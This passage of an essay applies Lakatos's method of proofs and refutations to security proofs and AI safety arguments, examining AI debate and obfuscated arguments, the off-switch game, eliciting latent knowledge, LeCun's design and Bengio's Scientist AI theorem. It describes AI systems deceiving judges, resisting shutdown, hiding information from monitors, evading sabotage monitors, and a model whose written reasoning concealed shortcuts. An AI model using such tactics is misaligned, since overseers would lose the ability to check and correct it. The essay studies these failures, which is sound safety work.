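|---|---|
| Examples and counterexamples | 33% |
| Conjectures | 20% |
| Proof strategies | 14% |
| New concepts | 10% |
| Other, including clarification and social remarks | 23% |

One misunderstanding resembled the disputes about polyhedra. Some participants pictured the line as extending only one way from its pivot, a mistake Martin and Pease suspect came from the problem's name for the process, "windmill". A triangle with a point at its centre then looked like a counterexample. Other participants explained that the line extends in both directions, which resolved the objection.

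The percentages are less reliable than they look. Corneli, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument*, report that Martin and Pease did the coding together, so there is no measure of how often independent coders would agree. They also give the number of comments as 147 and say that ten went into more than one category. When one of them recoded the discussion with a single category per comment, the five types had nearly equal shares, with examples at about 20%. Examples were clearly important, but their exact share depends on the coding rules.

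Martin and Pease also sampled discussions on MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians answer each other's questions. In 37% of them, someone acknowledged and corrected an error. This figure leaves out any errors that the participants missed. The site's users expect informal, tentative answers, so admitting a mistake there is probably easier than withdrawing a published proof or a company's safety claim.

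Neither dataset shows that Lakatos's method produces better proofs. Martin and Pease write that with enough ingenuity they could fit most of the examples into one or more of Lakatos's categories, and that the same exchange could fit different categories depending on context. This flexibility makes the scheme hard to refute. The Olympiad participants knew that the statement was true and that a fairly elementary proof existed, whereas people assessing a new AI design do not know whether it is safe.

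In *Lakatos-style collaborative mathematics through dialectical, structured and abstract argumentation* (2017), Pease, Lawrence and colleagues turned Lakatos's moves into a formal dialogue game. According to Corneli and colleagues, the game's rules specify who may make which move and how each move changes a shared record of the argument. Software then calculates which claims currently stand. Roughly, a claim stands if nobody has challenged it, or if other standing claims defeat every challenge.

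Suppose one player states Euler's formula, another answers with the picture frame, and the first replies that the frame is not a polyhedron. This reply is monster-barring, and it restores the formula if nobody questions the new definition. The model shows that programmers can state Lakatos's moves precisely enough for a computer to run them, but the result depends on which objections the players think of.

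### Why security proofs keep failing

In 2023 the security researchers Ross Anderson and Nicholas Boucher looked for the reasons in how people work together. They drew on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compares human thinking to a jazz musician improvising alone but relying on instruments, techniques and a style that other people developed. Anderson and Boucher suggest that security proofs also belong to genres, which are too narrow. Specialists learn what to put into a model and what to leave out, and many errors are in the parts they leave out.

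Anderson made such an error as a prospective doctoral student, when using a logic for analysing security protocols to "prove" that an electronic purse was secure. The logic let Anderson check that an electronic cheque was recent and authenticated under a suitable key. But the system encrypted with two keys, and Anderson and colleagues later found that the design did not tie them together properly.

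Other errors persist because no single group of specialists covers them. IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant processor, had passed a demanding US government evaluation of its hardware. Mike Bond and Jolyon Clulow showed in the early 2000s that its software commands were insecure. IBM had known about one of the attacks and had added a footnote to the manual asking users not to carry it out. Researchers gave IBM ten months' warning before publishing, but its software and hardware teams spent the time arguing about who was at fault.

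Anderson and Boucher also found that hidden characters that control text direction could deceive both large language models and people reading source code. Most of the source-code problems were fixed, but most of those in language models were not. Anderson and Boucher attribute the difference to culture, saying that engineers who maintain operating systems and compilers expect to issue security patches, while people who build neural networks generally do not.

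This explanation fits the SSH and Wi-Fi attacks well, because both exploited behaviour outside the part of the system the proofs described. It fits OAEP and OCB2 less well, because cryptographers made those mistakes in their own field. Anderson and Boucher accept this for OAEP. They recall that proofs like OAEP's were incomprehensible on paper, except perhaps to insiders, but seemed to make perfect sense when Bellare or Rogaway presented them at a blackboard. An author's persuasive explanation may therefore leave listeners more confident than the written proof justifies.

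Anderson and Boucher selected failures as their examples and did not compare them with proofs that held up, so their account cannot show how much narrow genres raise the failure rate. It does support including at least one reviewer from outside the field that produced the argument, as a precaution. For an AI safety case, that reviewer might be someone who runs the servers or handles security incidents and knows which of the case's assumptions people routinely break.

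### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians trust a theorem more because of what their community does with it than because of the written proof. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) describes how mathematicians typically explore a question together, then try to convince sceptics, and finally teach the result if it survives. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected no comparable process for proofs about computer programs, and concluded that program verification was "bound to fail".

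That prediction was too pessimistic. Computers can check every step of a long proof, including the tedious ones, if each step is made explicit. In 2012 Georges Gonthier's team finished a machine-checked version, about 170,000 lines long, of a 255-page proof in algebra. Formal verification has also produced useful software. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, counts the operating-system kernel seL4 among the most secure systems ever built. Its 8,700 lines of code come with 200,000 lines of proof.

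But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that a proof alone is not enough. The seL4 team proved that the kernel keeps secrets confidential, and a few years later researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that extracts secrets through timing, which the proof did not cover. People also have to understand what the theorem states. Böhme reports that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

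Böhme's answer is to apply Lakatos's method to security and treat a finished proof as the start of the next round of attacks:

1. Verify the system, with its assumptions and required security properties written down.
2. Attack the real system despite the proof.
3. If an attack succeeds, find the assumption, property or part of the formal model that allowed it, and change the formal description so that the attack now shows up as a violation.
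4. Fix the system, verify it again and return to the second step.

For seL4, lemma incorporation would mean adding a requirement that running time not depend on secrets. A patch that blocks one known version of Spectre without changing the theorem would be closer to exception-barring. Attackers can also use written assumptions to decide where to start. Bognar and colleagues listed nine assumptions behind the security proofs of two designs for protecting code on small processors, and found a way to exploit each one.

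Böhme presents this loop as a substitute for the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought indispensable, but it seems more like a better-organised version of that process, because people still have to think of the attacks. Böhme wants to recruit outsiders to do this by paying rewards for reported flaws. The loop ends when nobody can find another attack, which may mean that the system is secure or that the attackers lacked skill, time or motivation. Böhme acknowledges that a system may look secure only because nobody has had a reason to break it.

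### When the counterexample is an accident

A false theorem about polyhedra can stay in textbooks for decades without hurting anyone, but people may discover a hidden lemma in a safety argument when the deployed system causes the harm that the argument ruled out. Böhme's loop works for most software because developers can release a patch and the damage from one attack is usually limited. It would be a poor way to learn about a design whose first serious failure could kill thousands of people.

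Lemma incorporation also does less for a safety argument than for a theorem. It makes the argument's assumptions explicit, but the developer still has to show that they hold. "All polyhedra that flatten after losing a face satisfy the formula" remains true when someone finds a polyhedron shaped like a picture frame, because the theorem doesn't cover it. "The system is safe if its monitor catches every attempt at sabotage" also remains true if the monitor misses an attempt, but people may then be harmed. And while a cube's properties are fixed, a condition that was true of the old model may be false of the new one after retraining.

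Developers can reduce the danger by looking for counterexamples to individual steps before deployment. One of Lakatos's rules is to list the premises of a proof and try to refute each of them, even if the theorem seems secure. In the dialogue, a pupil finds the picture frame by looking for a solid that would not flatten. Real mathematicians mostly waited for counterexamples to turn up. Lhuilier, for example, thought of a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it after noticing double crystals in a friend's mineral collection.

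For an AI system, such a search might mean testing in a simulation whether a monitor misses sabotage. Finding a failure there refutes a step of the safety argument without causing an accident. Researchers can do some of this work before anyone builds the system, as they did when they revised AI safety via debate, a proposal for having AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

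## What happened to earlier safety arguments for AI designs

### AI safety via debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements about the answers. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

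Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge needs to follow only this line of argument, without knowing everything else about the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

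They also proved a theorem in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. The theorem replaces the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length). Without help, this judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If an AI system supplies solutions to check, the judge can also solve problems in NP, which includes many puzzles that seem hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can solve problems in PSPACE, which includes every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

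Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Alice has to state how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of Alice's is wrong. The other debater, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits that half again. After at most seven rounds they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, this takes 100 rounds.

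Bob has to know which half is wrong every time, and for a huge range that takes an enormous calculation. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can do it. Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only". In their one experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them, so the experiment did not test most ways of lying.

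### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues then had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, some debaters made a vague statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers therefore let opponents question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

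In 2020, researchers studying debate between AIs as a safety method reported a problem they couldn't fix, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can construct a long argument that contains a fatal error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the error either.

Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. They pick a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argue that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps is false. If A is true, it doesn't imply F, and if A is false, the first step is wrong. The debater can defend each step the same way, with a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, one of which is false. An opponent who challenges a step at random has a one in 1,024 chance of finding it.

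The judge can't reject all long arguments, because many true conclusions need them. A dishonest debater can also insist that an honest argument must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and colleagues found they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics problems they had been studying. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or would still be correct despite a few errors.

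The 2018 theorem is still correct, but it assumes debaters can always find the error, which real debaters often can't do. This is a model mismatch rather than a hidden lemma, because Irving and colleagues stated openly that their debaters had unlimited computing power. The trials with people showed that this assumption mattered in ordinary arguments about physics.

### Repairs to debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the first repair in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They proved that a debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher payoff even with limited computing time, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares this to making a programmer document why every piece of a program works. Lakatos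 would probably have called the repair exception-barring, because it restricts the claim to arguments short enough to write out, much as some mathematicians restricted Euler's formula to convex solids.

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 repair, again lets debaters narrow the dispute, but Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The reward depends on how wrong the estimate was and whether Alice got the direction right.

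Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater, Alice or Bob, knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can only guess, so she will probably pick a true subclaim. Bob's estimate for that subclaim is off by only 0.1, and if Alice obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

A dishonest Bob could use the same method against an honest Alice, by giving slightly low estimates for many true subclaims. The theorem therefore requires the honest argument to be stable, meaning that if the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most ρε, for some fixed ρ. When ρ is small, a few errors in the subclaims rarely change the answer to the main claim.

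| Support for the main claim | ρ |
|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support it, and a majority is enough | About 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support it, and a majority is enough | 50 |
| A proof has 99 steps, and all of them must be right | 99 |

Adding the stability condition is lemma incorporation, because the condition comes from the premise that failed in the trials. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, Alice will lose on average. This makes the debate less useful, but instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice win.

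In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an online summary of the work, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. Barnes had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the new rules reject both if they are unstable. The stability condition may also be hard to meet. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that most computations in practice have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to spell out what a question means before giving evidence, and a mistake there can ruin everything that follows.

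The main theorem in the first version of the 2025 paper was wrong. According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, the error came from the definition of stability, which used the probability of each subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now coauthors.

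The check for empty guarantees is also needed for the corrected theorem. The theorem's limit on the size of Bob's strategy includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about a billion with ten subclaims and 2²⁹⁷ with 99. The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists, but nobody can carry out the construction because it uses the true answers at every step. Developers would have to hope that training finds such a strategy. Koblitz and Menezes objected to Bellare's HMAC proof on similar grounds.

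### Debate in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules that work for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

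If Alice falsely claims that most of 99 studies support a conclusion, and lists 66 that she says do, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If the debate has five such levels, his chance of catching the lie is at least about one in 1,024 (4⁻⁵). Repeating the debate about 3,000 times would give him a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every branch would mean examining about 9.5 billion (99⁵) subclaims.

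Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question, whereas the 2025 theorem covered only the average over many questions. Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do much better if they treat human judgement as a black box, using people's answers to questions but nothing about how people reach them. The need for stability is therefore not specific to one proof, and researchers would have to change the model to go beyond it.

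In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They replace it with a single model that has to convince a checker. One of their methods works under a related condition, that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. They cite a proof by other researchers that no method of this kind can work for every computation.

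None of these theorems shows that a trained system would be safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, considered an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an isolated datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a report, and is then reset. The developer would have to show four things:

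1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which each plays its best strategy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes few mistakes.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Besides a solution to obfuscated arguments, this case needs people to judge the final subclaims reliably, so a bias that most people share would undermine it. The case also needs evidence that the system is not avoiding some winning arguments to stop training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues wrote that they didn't know how to get robust evidence of this, and that nobody could yet make a strong argument for alignment from their sketch. Their sketch also relied on the prover-estimator protocol, which was unpublished at the time. The first theorem published about the protocol turned out to be wrong.

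Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested the first of the four claims by training language models in prover-estimator debate. The models did not reach the honest equilibrium. They exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled on strategies that conveyed no useful information. This is only one set of experiments, and it used the older rules; Li and colleagues expect theirs to make training more stable. Still, the theorems leave this claim open, and the evidence so far is against it.

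### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal may resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell suggested making robots uncertain about what people want. Such a robot would treat a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that its planned action was bad.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. The person knows which is true and switches the robot off only if the action is harmful.

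| Robot's choice | Value if the action is good | Value if the action is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 6 |

In general, if U is the unknown value of the action, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the value of acting, E[U], or of switching off, which is zero. The advantage of waiting disappears when the robot is certain of U, and it shrinks if people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so acting is better once e exceeds 40%.

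Ryan Carey soon showed that a programming error can remove the robot's reason to wait. Suppose an action is really worth −10, but because of an error the robot considers only two possible values, 10 (60% likely) and 2 (40% likely). The robot then expects to gain 6.8 by acting, and the same by waiting for a perfect judge, since it sees no case in which anyone should stop it. If the judge errs 5% of the time, the robot expects only 6.46 from waiting, so it acts and regards any attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

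The inequality is still true, but Carey's example violates the safety argument's assumption that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. The Scientist AI argument relies on a similar assumption. Carey recommended looking for designs in which obeying a shutdown command depends on one small, verified component rather than on a complete and correct model of human preferences.

In 2024 Garber and colleagues also questioned whether the person knows enough, by studying a version of the game in which the robot and the person have different information. They found that a robot may avoid shutdown even when it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational. For example, if only the robot can tell whether an action is good, the best joint plan is for the robot to take the action if it is good and switch itself off otherwise, since waiting for the person to decide would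 gain nothing. This is harmless if the robot has the right goals, but dangerous if it has Carey's programming error, because the person has left the decision to the robot.

The argument is even less informative about today's language models. Their developers don't give them an explicit list of possible human preferences with probabilities attached, so the calculation doesn't describe how they respond to a shutdown command. Someone would have to show separately that training makes them behave like the robot in the game.

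### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

Debate is best suited to conclusions that a model can justify step by step, but models also learn patterns from data that they may be unable to justify this way. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, published a report on how to make a model reveal such knowledge, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge.

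In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The predicted video would look normal, although the system's internal state might contain the information that the diamond was gone. ARC wanted to train a "reporter", a program that uses this internal state to answer questions about the vault.

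Developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. A reporter that faithfully translates the system's knowledge would do well on these cases, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when that person would be mistaken, which is when the developers most need the truth.

ARC looked for solutions with what it called the builder-breaker method:

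1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter and explains why it should produce honest answers.
2. The breaker describes a plausible situation in which this training would produce the reporter that imitates a person.
3. The builder changes the proposal or drops it, and the breaker tries again.

One plausible counterexample, even one that seems unlikely, is enough to defeat a proposal, and researchers can find it without training a model. ARC ruled out whole classes of ideas this way in its own analysis.

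| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Prefer the simplest reporter | The system represents the world so differently from people that translating is more complicated than imitating a person |
| Prefer the reporter that needs least computation | Translating may take longer than imitating a person |
| Penalise inconsistent answers | The reporter imitates someone whose beliefs are consistent but wrong |
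| Reward answers that help another AI system | The reporter hides useful information in its choice of words, while the plain meaning stays what a person would believe |

In January and February 2022, ARC invited outsiders to submit proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. ARC grouped many of the ideas into families and published counterexamples to them. It gave prizes for ideas it found useful, but none of the proposals solved the problem.

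Most of the failed proposals assumed that a measurable property, such as simplicity or consistency, separates an honest reporter from an imitator. The objections are local counterexamples in Lakatos's terms, since none of them shows that any real system is dishonest. The breaker's situations are also hypothetical, and people have to judge how plausible they are. ARC may therefore have rejected methods that would work on real models. But it found these weaknesses before anyone relied on the methods, using some prize money and staff time.

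ARC went on to study heuristic arguments, which are informal arguments about how a mathematical system behaves, but precise enough for a computer to check. UK AISI still lists heuristic arguments as an open problem, along with ways to estimate the probability of rare failures without first observing them in samples.

### LeCun's objective-driven design

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design that was supposed to be safe because of its structure. A "world model" predicts the results of possible actions. A cost module scores each predicted situation, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. Part of the cost module, the "intrinsic cost", is hard-wired, so the system can't change it by learning. Designers could add further cost terms as safety guardrails.

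In a Paris talk in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design not by fine-tuning". He contrasts these with language models, which developers make safer by training them further after they have learned to predict text.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun had left the most important part unspecified. LeCun's paper mentions pain, hunger and curiosity as possible intrinsic costs, along with social drives such as enjoying human company and praise. Byrnes argued that pain, hunger and curiosity give a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. The social drives were supposed to counteract this, but the paper gave them only a few phrases.

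Byrnes tried to fill the gap with a plausible method. People could label videos by whether the humans in them looked happy or were praising the robot. Engineers would then train a neural network on these labels and freeze it inside the cost module. The system might get an excellent score by keeping people drugged and grateful. It might get an even better one by watching videos with certain odd textures, because the network's training data contained nothing like them. A planner that searches widely for low-cost actions will tend to find such errors. Freezing the network stops the system from tampering with it, but also prevents the errors from being corrected.

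Byrnes acknowledged that LeCun might have had a different method in mind. Byrnes thinks a solution exists, because most people have social drives. He guesses that hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code could describe the equivalent part of the human brain, but nobody knows what those lines are. The system description is incomplete, in the terms Koblitz and Menezes use for security proofs. No one can check whether the design is safe until someone specifies the costs.

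LeCun has responded to demands for a solution to alignment by comparing AI with turbojets, cars and rockets. Nobody "solved" their safety in advance, and he describes making things reliable as "a process of continuous & iterative refinement". Aircraft became safe this way because engineers could run a jet engine on a test stand until it failed. But iterative refinement, like Böhme's loop of attacks and repairs, works less well for a system that can hide its faults or whose first serious failure would be a catastrophe.

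The reply also makes the original claim of control by construction much weaker, because if safety depends on years of refinement, the design doesn't provide it by itself. LeCun can still argue that the design makes refinement easier, which is a real advantage over a single large network. Engineers know which component predicts, which scores and which plans, and they can see which predicted outcome led the system to choose an action if they can interpret the prediction.

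LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops these systems, so the argument now applies to a commercial design. The published evidence is mainly about the world model. Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025 after training it on over a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot video. It could plan how robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories should pick up and move objects to match a goal image. This shows that one part of the design works, but matching an image doesn't test whether a cost module can represent human welfare, and Byrnes's objection still applies as of 2026.

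### Readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some researchers argue that this makes them safer because people and monitoring programs can check the text for harmful plans. This works only while the text reveals how the model makes its decisions. A new design could remove that evidence by passing numbers instead of words between steps, and a change in training can make the text a less accurate record of those decisions. Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The reasoning became less open about shortcuts, and the model took more shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention.

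## A close reading of the Scientist AI argument

The accident with Gemini 4 Argon illustrates how developers who reward or penalise a model's outputs may teach it something they did not intend. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, has proposed a design that never rewards a model for the effects of its answers. His nonprofit, LawZero, hopes to build this "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own.

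*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument that a Scientist AI would be safe. The argument consists of a central theorem and a good deal of prose around it. The paper uses words such as "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow from stated premises, and "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for the rest, which makes the argument easier to examine.

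### The design

Language models first learn by imitating text, and the people who wrote that text had their own aims. Bengio and colleagues try to keep those aims out of the predictor by labelling its training data. In a step they call contextualization, software turns each source into a statement that is certainly true. If someone wrote on a web page that the Earth is flat, the software records that a certain author wrote this on a certain date. It enters only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements as facts.

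The predictor then learns to explain these records. To explain why somebody wrote that the Earth is flat, it has to estimate whether the Earth is flat, along with other possible causes, such as whether the writer belongs to a group that believes it. Users should then be able to ask whether a claim is true instead of what a person would say about it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that if flat-Earth pages flooded the internet, the predictor would mostly learn more about the people who write them.

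Training aims at the Bayesian posterior. Each possible theory of the world starts with a weight, its prior, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. The posterior probability of a statement is the weighted average of the theories' predictions. If a theory with 80% of the weight gives a drug a 90% chance of working, and a theory with the other 20% gives it a 40% chance, the posterior probability that the drug works is 80%. No computer can do this calculation for every theory that language and code can express, so a neural network approximates the result.

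The predictor only outputs probabilities. Ordinary code, which people can audit, controls what is released. Before releasing an answer, this code gets two probabilities from the predictor: the probability of a specified harm if the answer goes out, and the probability if it doesn't. It then compares their log-odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). Going from one in a million to two in a million doubles the odds, so the log-odds rise by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the increase from releasing the answer reaches a threshold, the code withholds it. The same guardrail could check the actions of another AI system.

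### Consequence-invariant training

Informally, training is consequence-invariant if nothing in it rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause, or what anyone expects them to cause. This rules out training on users' approval. It also rules out the seemingly harmless practice of choosing between saved versions of a predictor by how accurate they were after release. For example, if one version forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may respond by withdrawing their money, which could cause the failure. A developer who keeps the most accurate version may therefore be selecting for self-fulfilling forecasts. Training on a fixed set of old records avoids this, and the predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including those of its own answers.

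The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses relabelling, which swaps possible futures with one another while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For example, a relabelling could exchange heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if each update treats the relabelled predictor exactly as it treats the original.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves one step left or right at a time, partly in response to the predictor's forecasts. The setup treats left and right as mirror images. If the predictor does too, and it pushes the number toward +5 from one side, it must push it equally toward −5 from the other, so it cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It can still hold the number at zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

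The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has, and it is hard to name one that swaps a future where operators keep control with one where they lose it. Bengio and colleagues call this caveat critical but don't analyse it. They also haven't worked out exactly how the formal definition relates to the informal rule. A predictor in training will usually lack the symmetry because of its errors, so Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process.

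### The theorem and its proof

The designer chooses a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and limits how much the guarded system may raise the event's log-odds compared with a system that never answers. A predictor is "dangerous" if it exceeds that limit. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data, so the theorem concerns ν_t(dangerous), the probability that the predictor is dangerous after t training steps.

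The training loss measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible losses into narrow bands and define two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

Theorem 5.26 then states that

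ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

The proof is short. The probability that the predictor is dangerous is the average of the bands' dangerous shares, weighted by the probability that the predictor is in each band. Each share is at most C_bad times its starting value, which was at most R_shell. Every share is therefore at most C_bad · R_shell, and so is their weighted average.

If R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 10³, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is 10⁹, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. A share grows by a factor of about 10³ if it doubles ten times and about 10⁹ if it doubles thirty times. The two cases therefore differ by only twenty doublings, and a large training run has many thousands of updates.

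The theorem formally requires only that some finite C_bad exists, which is always true when there are finitely many bands. Bengio and colleagues assume that training cannot produce any kind of predictor that had zero probability at the start. So if a band contains dangerous predictors after training, they must have made up some share s of it before. No share can exceed 1, so training multiplied s by at most 1/s, and the largest 1/s across the bands can serve as C_bad. With starting shares of 10⁻⁹ in one band and 10⁻¹² in another, this gives C_bad = 10¹² and a bound of 1,000. A C_bad chosen this way always gives a bound of at least 1.

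The only substantive claim is therefore that C_bad is small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. Consequence-invariance is their reason for expecting a small C_bad, but the proof does not use it.

The theorem also covers one training step at a time. With a bound of one in a million per step, the chance that at least one of 1,000 saved versions is dangerous could be as high as one in a thousand.

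### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compared this to winning at the board game Go by playing random moves. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a win takes about 100 such moves, the probability of winning is 10⁻²⁰⁰. In the 2026 paper, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong approvals for each user. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

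Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative. But that number depends almost entirely on independence. A network computes all its answers with the same weights, so one fault could lower every estimate of harm at once. If 1% of the predictors in some band had that fault, R_shell would be at least 1%, however many approvals the harm required.

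The guardrail may not work with an untrained predictor, which may answer about 50% to every question. Its estimate of harm is then about the same whether the code releases an answer or withholds it. The guardrail blocks an answer only if releasing it raises that estimate by more than a threshold, so any guardrail with a threshold clearly above zero lets everything through. This is probably harmless if the system only answers questions, because the answers contain no information. But if the predictor guards a chatbot that would seriously harm its users when unsupervised, nearly every untrained predictor is dangerous, and R_shell, the share in the worst band, would be close to 1.

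A limit on the predicted chance of harm itself would prevent this, since 50% would exceed any sensible limit. Bengio and colleagues use such a limit in an appendix, where they argue that starting near 50% makes the predictor cautious. However, the guardrail they define uses the difference instead. A second theorem in the appendix also helps. It bounds each band separately and weights it by how much training visits it, so the untrained predictors drop out once training has moved on.

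In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio asked what evil can come from a randomly initialised network and answered, "Not much, right?" That is reasonable for a typical random network, which predicts almost nothing correctly. But the theorem compares a trained predictor with random networks that have the same loss. A random network that predicted as well as a trained one would be far more capable than a typical one, and it is less obvious that few such networks are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need this stronger claim and support it with an argument about geometry.

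In the appendix's theorem, the dangerous share of a band is at most e raised to the power of several correction terms minus d·Ψ. Here d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how strongly the geometry of the band disfavours harmful patterns of error. Suppose d is a million and the corrections add up to 100. If Ψ is 0.001, the bound is e⁻⁹⁰⁰, which is negligible. If Ψ is 0.0001, the bound is 1. Nobody has measured Ψ, and Bengio and colleagues note that it could collapse if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

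### Does training make them more common?

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because no training signal favours dangerous predictors. Such predictors could become more common only if danger happened to correlate with something training does favour, such as accuracy or consistency.

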